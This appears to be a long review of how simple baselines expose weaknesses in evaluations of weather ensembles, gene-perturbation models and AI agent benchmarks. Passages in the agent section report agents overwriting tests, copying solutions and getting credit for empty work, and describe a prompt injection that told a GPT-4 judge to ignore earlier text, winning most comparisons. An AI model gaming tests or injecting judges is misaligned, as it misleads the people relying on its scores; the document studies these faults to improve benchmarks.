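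| Ensemble | Reduction in overall temperature error | Reduction in error when predicting whether a heat record will fall | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw physics-based | – | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected physics-based | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

(The reductions are relative to the raw physics-based ensemble, three days ahead. The last column covers forecasts up to five days ahead.)

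Both learned models did better than the physics-based ensemble, whether raw or corrected. But correction alone reduced the ensemble's overall error by 14 points, compared with GenCast's 17, so comparing GenCast with only the raw ensemble would have greatly exaggerated its advantage. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the learned models, partly because it predicted too many. For three-day forecasts, it predicted about 1.4 heat records for every one that occurred, while the learned models predicted close to the right number.

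In June 2026, Zhang and a co-author, Sebastian Engelke, had said they suspected that learned ensembles would also struggle with unprecedented weather (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*). The results for 2022 suggest otherwise for heat, and measurements from weather stations confirm them. Wessel and colleagues didn't test record cold, wind or storms, so it's unclear whether learned ensembles have the same advantage for those.

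## Can deep learning predict the effect of switching off a gene better than an average can?

So far, deep learning has not reliably beaten an average at predicting the effect of switching off a gene. In 2025, seven deep-learning models failed to beat very simple baselines at predicting how cells respond to changes in their genes. Other researchers replied that faulty scoring had hidden what the models had learned. Studies from 2026 support part of that reply, but the methods that most clearly beat an average in those studies were mostly simple.

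### The task and its baselines

A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows how active that gene is. With CRISPR tools, biologists can switch a chosen gene off or turn it up, and then count the RNA in thousands of individual cells. They call such a change a perturbation. The results show how one gene affects the others, which can help find drug targets. But humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and the effects differ between types of cell. Nobody can run all those experiments, so researchers want models that predict the results.

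Three baselines are common:

- **No change** predicts that every gene stays as active as it is in untreated cells.
- **The training mean** predicts the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. Its forecast is the same whichever gene the experiment targets.
- **The additive baseline** is for perturbing two genes at once, and adds up their separate effects. If some third gene has an activity of 10 normally, 12 after the first perturbation and 9 after the second, the baseline predicts 10 + 2 − 1, or 11, for the pair.

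The first two are trivial baselines. The additive baseline has much more to go on, because somebody must already have measured each perturbation separately.

Early comparisons often used weaker baselines. GEARS is a neural network that uses known relationships between genes. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024) tested it on single genes absent from its training data. They compared it with a prediction of no change, a model of how genes regulate one another, and an older network called CPA, which its developers had not designed for such genes. They did not include the training mean.

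### Seven deep models against simple rules

The best-known test is *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025). It compares GEARS, CPA and five single-cell foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) with the baselines above.

Their first test used an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits and measured the distance between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes. Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs. The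 overall result held for other sets of genes, including those that changed most, and for the correlation between predicted and observed changes.

The additive baseline can't identify the gene pairs that interest biologists most, those whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, 5,035 showed such an interaction. The researchers checked whether the models' largest departures from the sum matched real interactions, and no model did better than the no-change baseline. That baseline can identify some interactions because its predictions differ most from the sum when the separate effects are large, and in those cases the joint effect is sometimes smaller than the sum. The deep models rarely predicted a joint effect larger than the sum and were seldom right when they did.

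In the second test, five of the seven models predicted the effects of switching off single genes that were missing from the training data. The test used three datasets, from K562 cells and a line of retinal cells called RPE1. None of the five models consistently beat the training mean or a linear model that describes each gene with ten numbers, much as matrix factorisation does.

For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation, so these models were themselves making nearly constant guesses, which helps to explain this result.

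Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But the team mostly used default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days. Three of the foundation models weren't designed for this task and needed an added linear layer.

Only the linear model, after pre-training on perturbations in the other cell line, consistently did best on the second test. Gene descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation, which were trained on huge collections of cells, also helped the linear model beat the training mean, but they had no consistent advantage over descriptions computed from the training data. Data from other perturbation experiments were therefore more useful than much larger collections of ordinary cells.

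Other groups had similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, found that a simple method outperformed the leading deep-learning models. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) found that averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

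### How an average can beat a repeat of the experiment

Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that such verdicts came largely from the metrics rather than the models.

Suppose an experiment measures 100 genes, and each perturbation raises just one of them by 3 units, a different one each time. Averaged over 100 perturbations, every gene rises by 0.03, so that is what the training mean predicts. Its total squared error for any one perturbation is

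2.97² + 99 × 0.03² ≈ 8.9

Suppose somebody repeats the experiment with so few cells that each of the 100 measurements is off by 0.4. The repeat has a total squared error of 100 × 0.4², or 16. The average has a lower error, even though the repeat clearly shows which gene rose and the average can't be used to tell one perturbation from another.

Blending the two does better still. If a is the share of the repeat in the blend, and the errors in the repeat are random, the expected squared error is

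(1 − a)² × 8.9 + a² × 16

This is lowest when a = 8.9 / (8.9 + 16), or about 0.36. A model trained to minimise squared error on such noisy data will therefore learn to predict mostly the average.

The same happens in real data. In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) blended the average response with independent repeat measurements for 490 perturbations in K562 cells. Squared error was lowest when the repeat made up only 20% of the blend. But the blend's correlation with the true pattern and the number of strongly affected genes it identified both kept rising as the repeat's share increased.

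The average can also do well on correlations, for a different reason. Perturbed cells may differ from untreated ones in similar ways whichever gene the experiment targets, for instance because they are under stress. The training average captures this shared response, so its predicted changes correlate with the observed ones even though it has no information specific to the target gene. Mejia, Miller and colleagues traced the average's high scores to such shared shifts in *Diversity by Design* (2025), using simulations and two real datasets.

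### Testing the metric before the models

Miller and colleagues propose checking each metric with two controls before using it to judge a model. The negative control is a prediction with no information specific to the perturbation, such as the training mean. The positive control is about as good as a prediction can be, such as a second set of measurements of the same perturbation. A well-calibrated metric scores the positive control much better than the negative one.

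In the example above, squared error fails this check because the positive control (the repeat) has an error of 16, while the negative control (the average) has an error of 8.9. A metric that gives more weight to the genes that changed can pass. If all the weight goes to the one gene that rose, the repeat has an error of 0.16 and the average has an error of 8.8.

Miller and colleagues tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets and found that squared error and the correlation between predicted and actual changes from untreated cells were often poorly calibrated. Weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently better calibrated. On the well-calibrated metrics, the deep-learning models beat the no-change, training-mean and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline.

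This argument is serious because the controls don't involve any of the models, so the check can't favour a metric merely because deep learning does well on it. The study also covered more datasets than the four Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used. Its argument suggests why so many models gave such bland predictions, and how to improve them. *Needles in the Haystack* (2026) used one of its new metrics as a training signal, and models from several families then improved on other, independent metrics.

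But the metrics can't fully explain why the deep models failed to beat the training mean. The linear model that used data from another cell line did beat it on the same error measure, so gene-specific information could improve a model's score.

Weighted metrics are also flawed, because they ignore false alarms, as did the weather tests that counted only record-breaking days. In the example, a model that predicted a rise of 3 for all 100 genes would have a weighted error of zero, despite being wrong about 99 of them. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a set of slides from November 2025, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze list this lack of negative examples as a drawback of scoring only the genes that changed most. This may matter in practice, since Alwani and Wang report in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* that the models exaggerate effects.

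The reply came from researchers with a stake in the outcome. Shift Bioscience (2025), a British company that works on reversing the ageing of cells, announced the study as its own research and promoted such models as a way to find drug targets. Bo Wang, a co-author of the reply, also co-wrote the paper that introduced scGPT. On the other side, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber have published their own regression method for single-cell data. These interests don't justify dismissing either argument, but they are a reason to want independent tests.

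### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition, tested this. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, switched off 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. It gave competitors some of the results and asked them to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics".

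The challenge used three metrics. The first was the average error across all genes, on which almost every model did worse than the baseline of predicting the average. The second measured whether a model identified the genes that became more or less active. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, measured whether a prediction was closer to the true result for its own perturbation than to the results for other perturbations.

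Teams discovered that they could raise their discrimination scores by multiplying their predictions. Suppose that switching off gene A raises two measured genes by 1 each, while switching off gene B leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second by 0.1. For A, a model predicts rises of 0.1 and 0.1, which is the right pattern but much too weak. The metric adds up the absolute differences:

| Prediction for A | Distance from A's true result | Distance from B's true result | Closer to |
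|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | B (wrong) |
| Multiplied by 10: 1 and 1 | 0 | 2.1 | A (right) |
| Multiplied by 100: 10 and 10 | 18 | 20.1 | A (right) |

The last prediction is ten times too large but still counts as correct. For very large predictions, the score depends only on which genes the model predicts will rise or fall. The average error would have revealed such exaggeration, but the rules did not penalize teams for doing worse than the average baseline on that metric. The leading teams therefore concentrated on the other two metrics.

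Arc Institute doesn't consider this strictly a bug, because a team still needed real biological information to find the affected genes and reach the top. Turbine, one of the competing companies, says in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) that the scaled predictions were not necessarily more biologically correct.

Simple and hybrid methods did well. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pre-trained network with statistics from the training data, such as how often each gene had responded to a perturbation. It did so after finding that purely AI-based approaches didn't consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three metrics. The third-placed entry was a statistical method that combined results from other cell lines and scaled them to suit the discrimination score. Turbine's entry, a regression model of a type first described in 1970, led the table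 for a time and finished 15th without pre-training. According to pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, the team in 14th place also used a lightweight model, which trained in minutes.

The company Turbine thinks simple models do well because there is much less data than there seems to be. The challenge dataset has about 300,000 cells, but cells with the same gene switched off are so alike that Turbine counts only 300 effective data points, one for each gene.

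Deep learning did better when entries were judged on more metrics. During the contest, the organisers added a prize for the best average ranking across seven metrics, open to the 50 entries with the highest scores on the original three. Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won it with a neural network pre-trained on about 7 million cells, some from its own perturbation experiments. The prize was based on how entries ranked against each other, so the network may not have beaten the naive baselines on all seven metrics.

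The 2026 challenge was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict perturbations in cell lines for which they received only the untreated state, and the final ranking combined six metrics to make tricks less effective. Illumina (2026), a maker of gene-sequencing machines, won and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a large data collection. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) puts the winning score at 0.4399 and says that the top seven teams all used real experiments. That fits the earlier finding that perturbation data help more than data from ordinary cells. Without a baseline's score, however, we can't tell how far the winner was ahead of an average.

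### Three benchmarks from late 2026

*AmbiModBench*, from September, subtracts the training mean's score from every result. Its main score is how often a method predicts the right direction of change for the 100 genes that changed most. Kernel ridge regression is a classical method that predicts mainly from the most similar training examples. Given descriptions of each gene's protein from a pre-trained model, it beat the training mean in RPE1 cells by 2.31 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.18), or about two more correct genes in every hundred. The advantage disappeared with only a tenth of the training data.

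Huang and colleagues detected no advantage in K562 cells, and their result on a third dataset was unclear. The one neural network in the comparison did no better than the training mean on any of the three datasets. But they tried only one configuration of it and didn't test GEARS, scGPT or the other published models.

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026) identified another fault in the scoring. Many methods predict a single profile of gene activity for each perturbation, while the real data contain many cells, so the testing software copies the prediction to match. A significance test then treats the copies as independent cells. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times as large as with one copy, although the copies add no information. Across all methods, 67.1% of the predicted effects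 counted as significant, compared with 69.2% for a baseline that consists only of the average of untreated cells.

This matters most for precision, the share of a method's predicted genes that really are among the most affected. When the researchers lengthened the list from 50 genes to as many as 4,000, the top-ranked method changed in 86.7% of the comparisons. They therefore based their main results, which average six datasets, on lists of 50 to 200 genes:

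| Method | Squared error (lower is better) | Correlation of changes | Overlap with the most affected genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with known gene functions | 12.68 | 54.77 | 7.19 |
| Random forest with scFoundation's descriptions of genes | 11.77 | 51.92 | 7.10 |
| Training mean | 12.40 | 48.92 | 6.65 |
| Linear model from the 2025 study | 14.31 | 47.70 | 6.09 |
| GEARS | 16.53 | 45.21 | 6.33 |
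| Large Perturbation Model (a neural network) | 25.14 | 26.70 | 4.42 |

(All values are multiplied by 100.)

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, beat the training mean on all three measures when it used scFoundation's descriptions. This suggests the foundation model had learned something useful, even if a simpler method was needed to extract it. The linear model from the 2025 study did worse than the mean. So did GEARS, even though the scores cover only genes that changed, which weakens the objection that unchanged genes dominate the result. But predicting the shared response still raises the correlation, and Panagopoulos and colleagues left every method on its default settings, which may have hurt the neural networks most.

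The November study, *The Delta Gap* by Gao (2026), shows that a correlation across all genes can be misleading. On 509 unseen perturbations in K562 cells, the activity levels predicted by GEARS had a correlation of 0.977 with the observed levels. Genes that are very active in untreated cells mostly stay very active, so even a poor model can score highly. For changes in activity, GEARS had a correlation of only 0.076, while predicting the average change in the training data gave 0.267.

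When Gao trained GEARS to predict the changes themselves, its correlation rose to 0.179, which was still lower than the average's. But GEARS now predicted the right direction for 68% of genes, compared with 57% for the average. Which one is better therefore depends on the measure, and according to Miller and colleagues, the correlation of changes from untreated cells is often poorly calibrated.

Gao's results need more confirmation than the other two. To fit the data on a small graphics card, Gao used only 30 cells per perturbation, which adds noise. The paper also reports a successful transfer to a different cell line, A549, but the cells in the second dataset are K562, the same line as in the first. That second dataset is the one on pairs of genes that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used.

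### What researchers agree and disagree on

Researchers on both sides now compare models with the training mean, and few would accept a high correlation across all genes as evidence that a model has learned the effects of perturbations. They also broadly agree that the choice of metric can change the ranking. They disagree mainly about how much today's deep models have learned about individual genes. Miller and colleagues think that well-calibrated metrics have answered the doubts, while a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says "the jury is still out".

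The choice of data can matter as much as the metric. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a rule that ignores the perturbation and predicts each gene's most common response. Its accuracy was between 0.62 and 0.80 on curated benchmarks but fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. A model that scores 0.75 on a curated benchmark may therefore have learned very little about how the effects of perturbations differ.

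Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest looking beyond gene activity to outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract. Turbine also wants to test models on the outcomes that matter to the models' users, because a cell's RNA is only an indirect sign of its condition.

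## What do an idle agent and plain repeated sampling score on agent tasks?

An idle agent usually scores close to zero on the agent tasks where researchers have tried one. But it passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a popular benchmark, which is more than an agent built on GPT-4o passed. Repeated sampling, which means asking a language model for many answers and keeping the best, sometimes matches much more elaborate systems at the same cost. It does worse on tasks where a good attempt has to build on earlier attempts.

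An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A program called the scaffold calls the model, gives it tools and combines its answers. An idle agent tests whether a benchmark gives credit for doing nothing. Comparing a scaffold with repeated sampling from the same model tests whether the scaffold adds anything.

### How doing nothing passed 38% of airline tasks

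In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or an online shop, and another language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and must follow the company's rules. At the end of the conversation, a scoring program compares the database with the state it should be in. On some tasks, the program also checks that the agent's replies contain specific text.

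*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that never replies passed 38% of airline customer-service tasks and 6% of retail ones. The GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline tasks. The idle agent can pass when a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, but doing nothing leaves the database in the same state. An agent that printed out the whole database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also passed tasks whose required text was somewhere in the data.

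The GPT-4o agent could still have been more useful than the idle one. Suppose that out of 100 airline tasks, it passed 20 of the 38 that needed no change and 15 of the other 62. A single success rate would not show that it had helped about a quarter of the customers who needed something changed, while the idle agent helped none, or that it had mishandled 18 requests it should have refused.

τ-bench also has a measure of reliability, which counts only the tasks that an agent passes on every one of several attempts. An ordinary agent's score tends to fall as the number of attempts rises, but the idle agent's stays at 38%, so on this measure it looks even better.

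An idle agent scores much lower on retail tasks, so the 38% figure doesn't apply to τ-bench as a whole. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The earlier figure of 6% would be about seven tasks. It isn't clear why the counts differ, but neither is large enough to affect most comparisons.

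For tasks that need no change, the scoring program could require the agent to look up the booking or give the customer the right reason for refusing. Reporting scores on these tasks separately would also help. Deleting them would be a poor remedy, because knowing when to refuse is part of the agent's job.

### An audit of ten popular benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks, which they chose for their popularity and range of subjects. They asked whether an agent could succeed at the tasks only if it had the intended skill, and found problems in seven benchmarks. They also asked whether the scoring program passed only work that had really succeeded, and again found problems in seven. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Apart from τ-bench, these were the main faults whose effect the researchers measured:

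| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Fix and extend software | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics processors | The tests covered too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Scoring accepted padded or empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
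| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Use a computer | Live websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

These faults vary greatly in size, so "seven in ten" doesn't mean that most published scores are badly wrong. An idle agent would reveal only some of them. It passed 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, but it couldn't have exposed the broken tasks in OSWorld, because those tasks made capable agents fail. Finding them requires running a correct solution and checking whether it passes.

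Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under the checklist, developers should keep the tests out of the agent's reach, reset the environment between tasks, and run a reference solution automatically. They should also report confidence intervals, a comparison such as the performance of human experts, and the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, met this last requirement, because its developers had reported results for a search engine. Yet a trivial agent costs almost nothing to run. When Zhu and colleagues tried an idle agent on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, it scored 0%, which should reassure readers that BIRD doesn't give credit for doing nothing.

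Applying the checklist takes judgement. The researchers failed WebArena on an item about implementation faults because an idle agent passed 4.4% of its tasks. They gave τ-bench full marks on the same item, but marked it down under two others for the tasks that an idle agent could pass.

### Constant answers and AI judges

Chatbot benchmarks often use a language model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compared the tested model's answer to each of 805 instructions with a reference model's answer and chose the better one. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this benchmark with "null models", which give the same answer to every instruction. Null models whose answer was just a persuasive claim to be excellent won less than 1% of the comparisons.

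To do better, the researchers had to attack the judge, GPT-4. They wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. In it, they told GPT-4 to ignore the earlier text and presented a new instruction, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. GPT-4 tended to pick the first of two identical answers, and they had arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win for them.

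This answer won 76.8% of the time after the benchmark's adjustment for length. Adding a string of odd characters to the front, found by automated search, raised the win rate to 86.5%. The best verified model won 57.5% of the time.

An ordinary constant answer scored almost nothing, so the 86.5% measures how easy it was to deceive one judge in 2024, not a baseline that models answering normally had to beat. The attack worked without access to the benchmark's instructions, so keeping test questions secret is not enough to protect a benchmark with an AI judge.

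### Shortcuts found by working agents

Agents that do a lot of work can also get credit without showing the skill a benchmark is meant to test. Shao, Chen and colleagues looked for such cases in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks (*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, July 2026). They had GPT-5.5 judge whether a benchmark had exposed a shortcut, whether the agent had used it, and whether the result had received credit. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, GPT-5.5 reported 31 cases of copying, 29 of them correctly, and missed nine others.

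The share of runs with a flaw that affected the score ranged from 0% to 67% across benchmarks. The highest rate was on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, where 494 of 960 runs passed and the judge found a flaw in 331 of those 494. In most of the 331, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, the judge found flaws in 24 of 36 runs. No other benchmark had a rate above 22%.

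These rates can't be combined into an overall rate. On five benchmarks, the researchers examined only runs that already looked suspicious. Another five had no flawed runs, but four of those were internal test suites.

A case similar to the idle agent on τ-bench occurred on WildClawBench, where an empty submission received full credit. Its score fell to zero once the researchers checked that the submitted files were valid. This was one of six flawed runs among the 105 suspicious ones they examined, so it doesn't show that an idle agent would generally do well on WildClawBench.

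In another case, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which others, and the researchers deliberately set up the test to list causes before their effects. A program that followed a very simple rule, considering only earlier variables as possible causes, scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 for one that ignored the order.

### Which benchmarks have developers repaired?

Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites with known security holes. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The scoring program only checked the database's log for a SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by putting one anywhere, even if it never ran. Fixing this and other faults removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

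Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, appears to give no credit for doing nothing. *Veritas* (2026) reports that an idle agent failed all 33 Terminal-Bench tasks tested and all 39 tasks tested on a related science benchmark. But the researchers had excluded another 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, mostly because the reference solutions failed or produced no verdict on their machines.

τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, still has 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, according to *Veritas*. An idle agent could pass these unless the scoring program also checks what the agent tells the customer.

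Many other repairs have corrected faults that made agents look worse than they were. Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 tasks, including 16 whose instructions and tests did not match. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) explains that the Terminal-Bench developers usually changed the test to accept any correct solution. In an earlier repair, the company Z.ai had rewritten the instructions to match the tests, which gave agents part of the solution.

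An agent that copied an email exactly used to fail all ten email-sending tasks in WorkBench, a set of office tasks, because of how the answer key stored line breaks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrects this. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) repairs a data-processing test that had rejected correct answers over details such as writing "true" instead of 1. It also drops 30 data columns whose correct values were in doubt, because pairs of experts agreed on them only 57.8% of the time.

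Some newer benchmarks measure both ends of the scale from the start. *BIABench* (2026), which tests the analysis of microscope images, scored a perfect submission at about 1 and one with no analysis at about 0. *CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments, tested a program that presses random keys, then tightened, replaced or removed four criteria that the program had passed too easily. The program still averages 31 overall, partly because it gets credit for finishing every experiment, and readers need that figure to interpret any other score.

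*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports normalised scores, where uninformative answers score 0% and perfect answers score 100%. On such a scale, the GPT-4o agent's airline result would have been (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −5%.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Even on a sound benchmark, a complicated scaffold can get credit for what the model would have done without it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued for comparing agents on cost as well as accuracy. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Several well-known scaffolds had models plan, reflect on their work and debug it on these problems.

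The researchers compared these scaffolds with some cheap alternatives:

- **Retry** runs the model again if its program fails the example tests that come with the problem.
- **Warming** does the same, but makes the model's output a little more random each time.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The leading scaffolds were no more accurate than these baselines. Among agents with similar accuracy, the cost of a run differed by a factor of almost 100. The researchers knew of no earlier paper that had compared a new scaffold with any of the three baselines on HumanEval, so readers had credited planning and reflection with gains that might have come from more attempts.

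Retrying works unusually well on HumanEval because the problems are short and the example tests show whether an attempt succeeded. An agent that cancels the wrong flight has no such test to reveal the mistake and can't start again. The researchers acknowledged that planning and reflection might help on harder programming tasks.

### Code evolution at $20 per problem

Code evolution is a more recent use of elaborate scaffolds. A language model writes programs, the scaffold scores them, and the model revises or combines some of them over many generations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to improve several mathematical results. One of its problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The program proposes positions and sizes, and a checker confirms that no circles overlap.

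*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code-evolution scaffolds with two baselines. Plain repeated sampling generates many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Unlike code evolution, neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when generating new ones.

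AlphaEvolve isn't publicly available, so the researchers used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, on the mathematical problems. For machine-learning competitions, they used AIDE, a specialised system.

| Tasks | Elaborate system | Limit for each method | Plain sampling against it | Sequential sampling against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 2 wins, 2 ties, 5 losses | 4 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
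| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours per competition | 2 wins, 8 losses | 6 wins, 4 losses |
| 10 optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | 8 wins | 8 wins |

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so a difference of one or two problems could easily be luck.

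The results support sequential sampling more strongly than plain sampling, which lost more often than it won on two of the three sets of tasks. Showing the model its earlier work seems to help, at least in the machine-learning competitions. It is less clear that the other features help, such as choosing which programs to develop further or switching between models.

The comparison was probably fair to ShinkaEvolve, because one of its developers helped with the runs and Gideoni did part of this work as an intern at Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models. But $20 is a small budget, and a larger search can find things a small one misses. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The three $20 methods found arrangements of 402 to 438 spheres, compared with 593 for AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much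 larger budget.

Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger budgets. They cite a later study that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems.

The instructions and problem statement sometimes mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem includes hints from experts, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one without them. If only one system in a comparison received the hints, any advantage it showed could therefore have come from the experts' knowledge.

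On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three $20 methods also reached 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered more functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This human change lowered the bound far more than any of the searches had on the original problem.

### Majority votes against evolved scaffolds

Some systems also use a language model to design scaffolds for other models. Gideoni and colleagues tested two of them, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The systems developed scaffolds for a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, using the 2024 questions, and the researchers tested the best ones on the 2025 questions. The main baseline was a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer is used.

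Majority voting scored higher on the 2025 questions than every scaffold found by automated search, including one chosen by plain repeated sampling. Between 2024 and 2025, accuracy fell by about five percentage points for voting and by more than ten for every automated method. The 2025 questions may have been harder, which would explain why all the scores fell, but not why the automated methods' scores fell more.

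The extra drop probably came from selecting a scaffold that had scored well partly by luck. Each scaffold answered the 2024 questions only three times, which gives its score a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, based on the researchers' figures for a five-vote scaffold. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the luckiest would appear about five points better than it really was. A search that picks the top scorer would select that lucky scaffold, and its advantage would disappear on new questions.

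When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times each, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from plain sampling in a single run. They then retested plain sampling's most promising scaffolds before choosing one, which improved the result without a more elaborate search. The new choice did about as well as a ten-answer vote.

### One agent or several

Many scaffolds divide the work among several copies of a model, which may make plans, debate or check each other's work. These systems use more computation than generating a single answer does, so a fair baseline needs the same computing budget.

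*PACE* (2026) pooled several hundred comparisons from earlier studies. Multi-agent systems scored 0.032 lower on average than a single agent giving one answer, and were ahead in 37% of the comparisons. Against a single agent that could sample several answers, they scored 0.051 lower on average and were ahead in 24%. The gap was 0.012 when the studies controlled how much thinking each side could do. About half of the single-answer comparisons came from one study, and giving every study equal weight narrows the single-answer gap to 0.010. On average, multi-agent systems show no advantage, but the evidence that they lower scores is weak.

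*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a reason why a single agent might do better than several. When one agent summarises its work for another, the summary can't contain more information about the problem than the original did, and it may contain less. A single agent still has all the information, though it may not use it well. In tests on three families of models, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts, given the same number of thinking tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes while reasoning).

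Multi-agent systems seem to help when a task splits into independent parts. *PACE* describes a study in which they did better on searches through financial data, which can run in parallel, and worse on software and planning tasks, where each step depends on the last. In another study, which used a broad test of knowledge, debate beat sampling by 0.013 and combining several models' answers beat sampling by 0.027, although the budgets were only approximately equal.

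*AgentBalance* (2025) is another exception to the general pattern. It presents a multi-agent design that selects models before setting how they communicate, and finds that single models often do worse on the same budget. With the smallest budget, the design scored 71.9 on a test of general knowledge, about ten points more than two other multi-agent designs. Since the design can mix different models, some of its advantage may come from good model selection, which is also possible with a single agent.

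Cost can vary just as much with the settings of one model. On *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests the design of software specifications, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.447, at maximum effort. At a lower setting it scored 0.274 for $0.47 per task, or 61% of the score for 10% of the cost. Someone comparing a new scaffold with the cheaper setting could report a large gain that the same model would have made on its own at a higher effort setting.

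### Crediting the model or the scaffold

Agent scores usually measure a model and its scaffold together. On ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service, the scaffold accounted for nearly all of the score. Kimi and Claude, two leading models, each scored 97.5, while a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom developed ComtradeBench, found two causes. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, so the models had few decisions to make. The scoring program checked the format of a submission and the agent's description of it but never compared the records with the true ones, so a set of invented records got the same score as the correct set.

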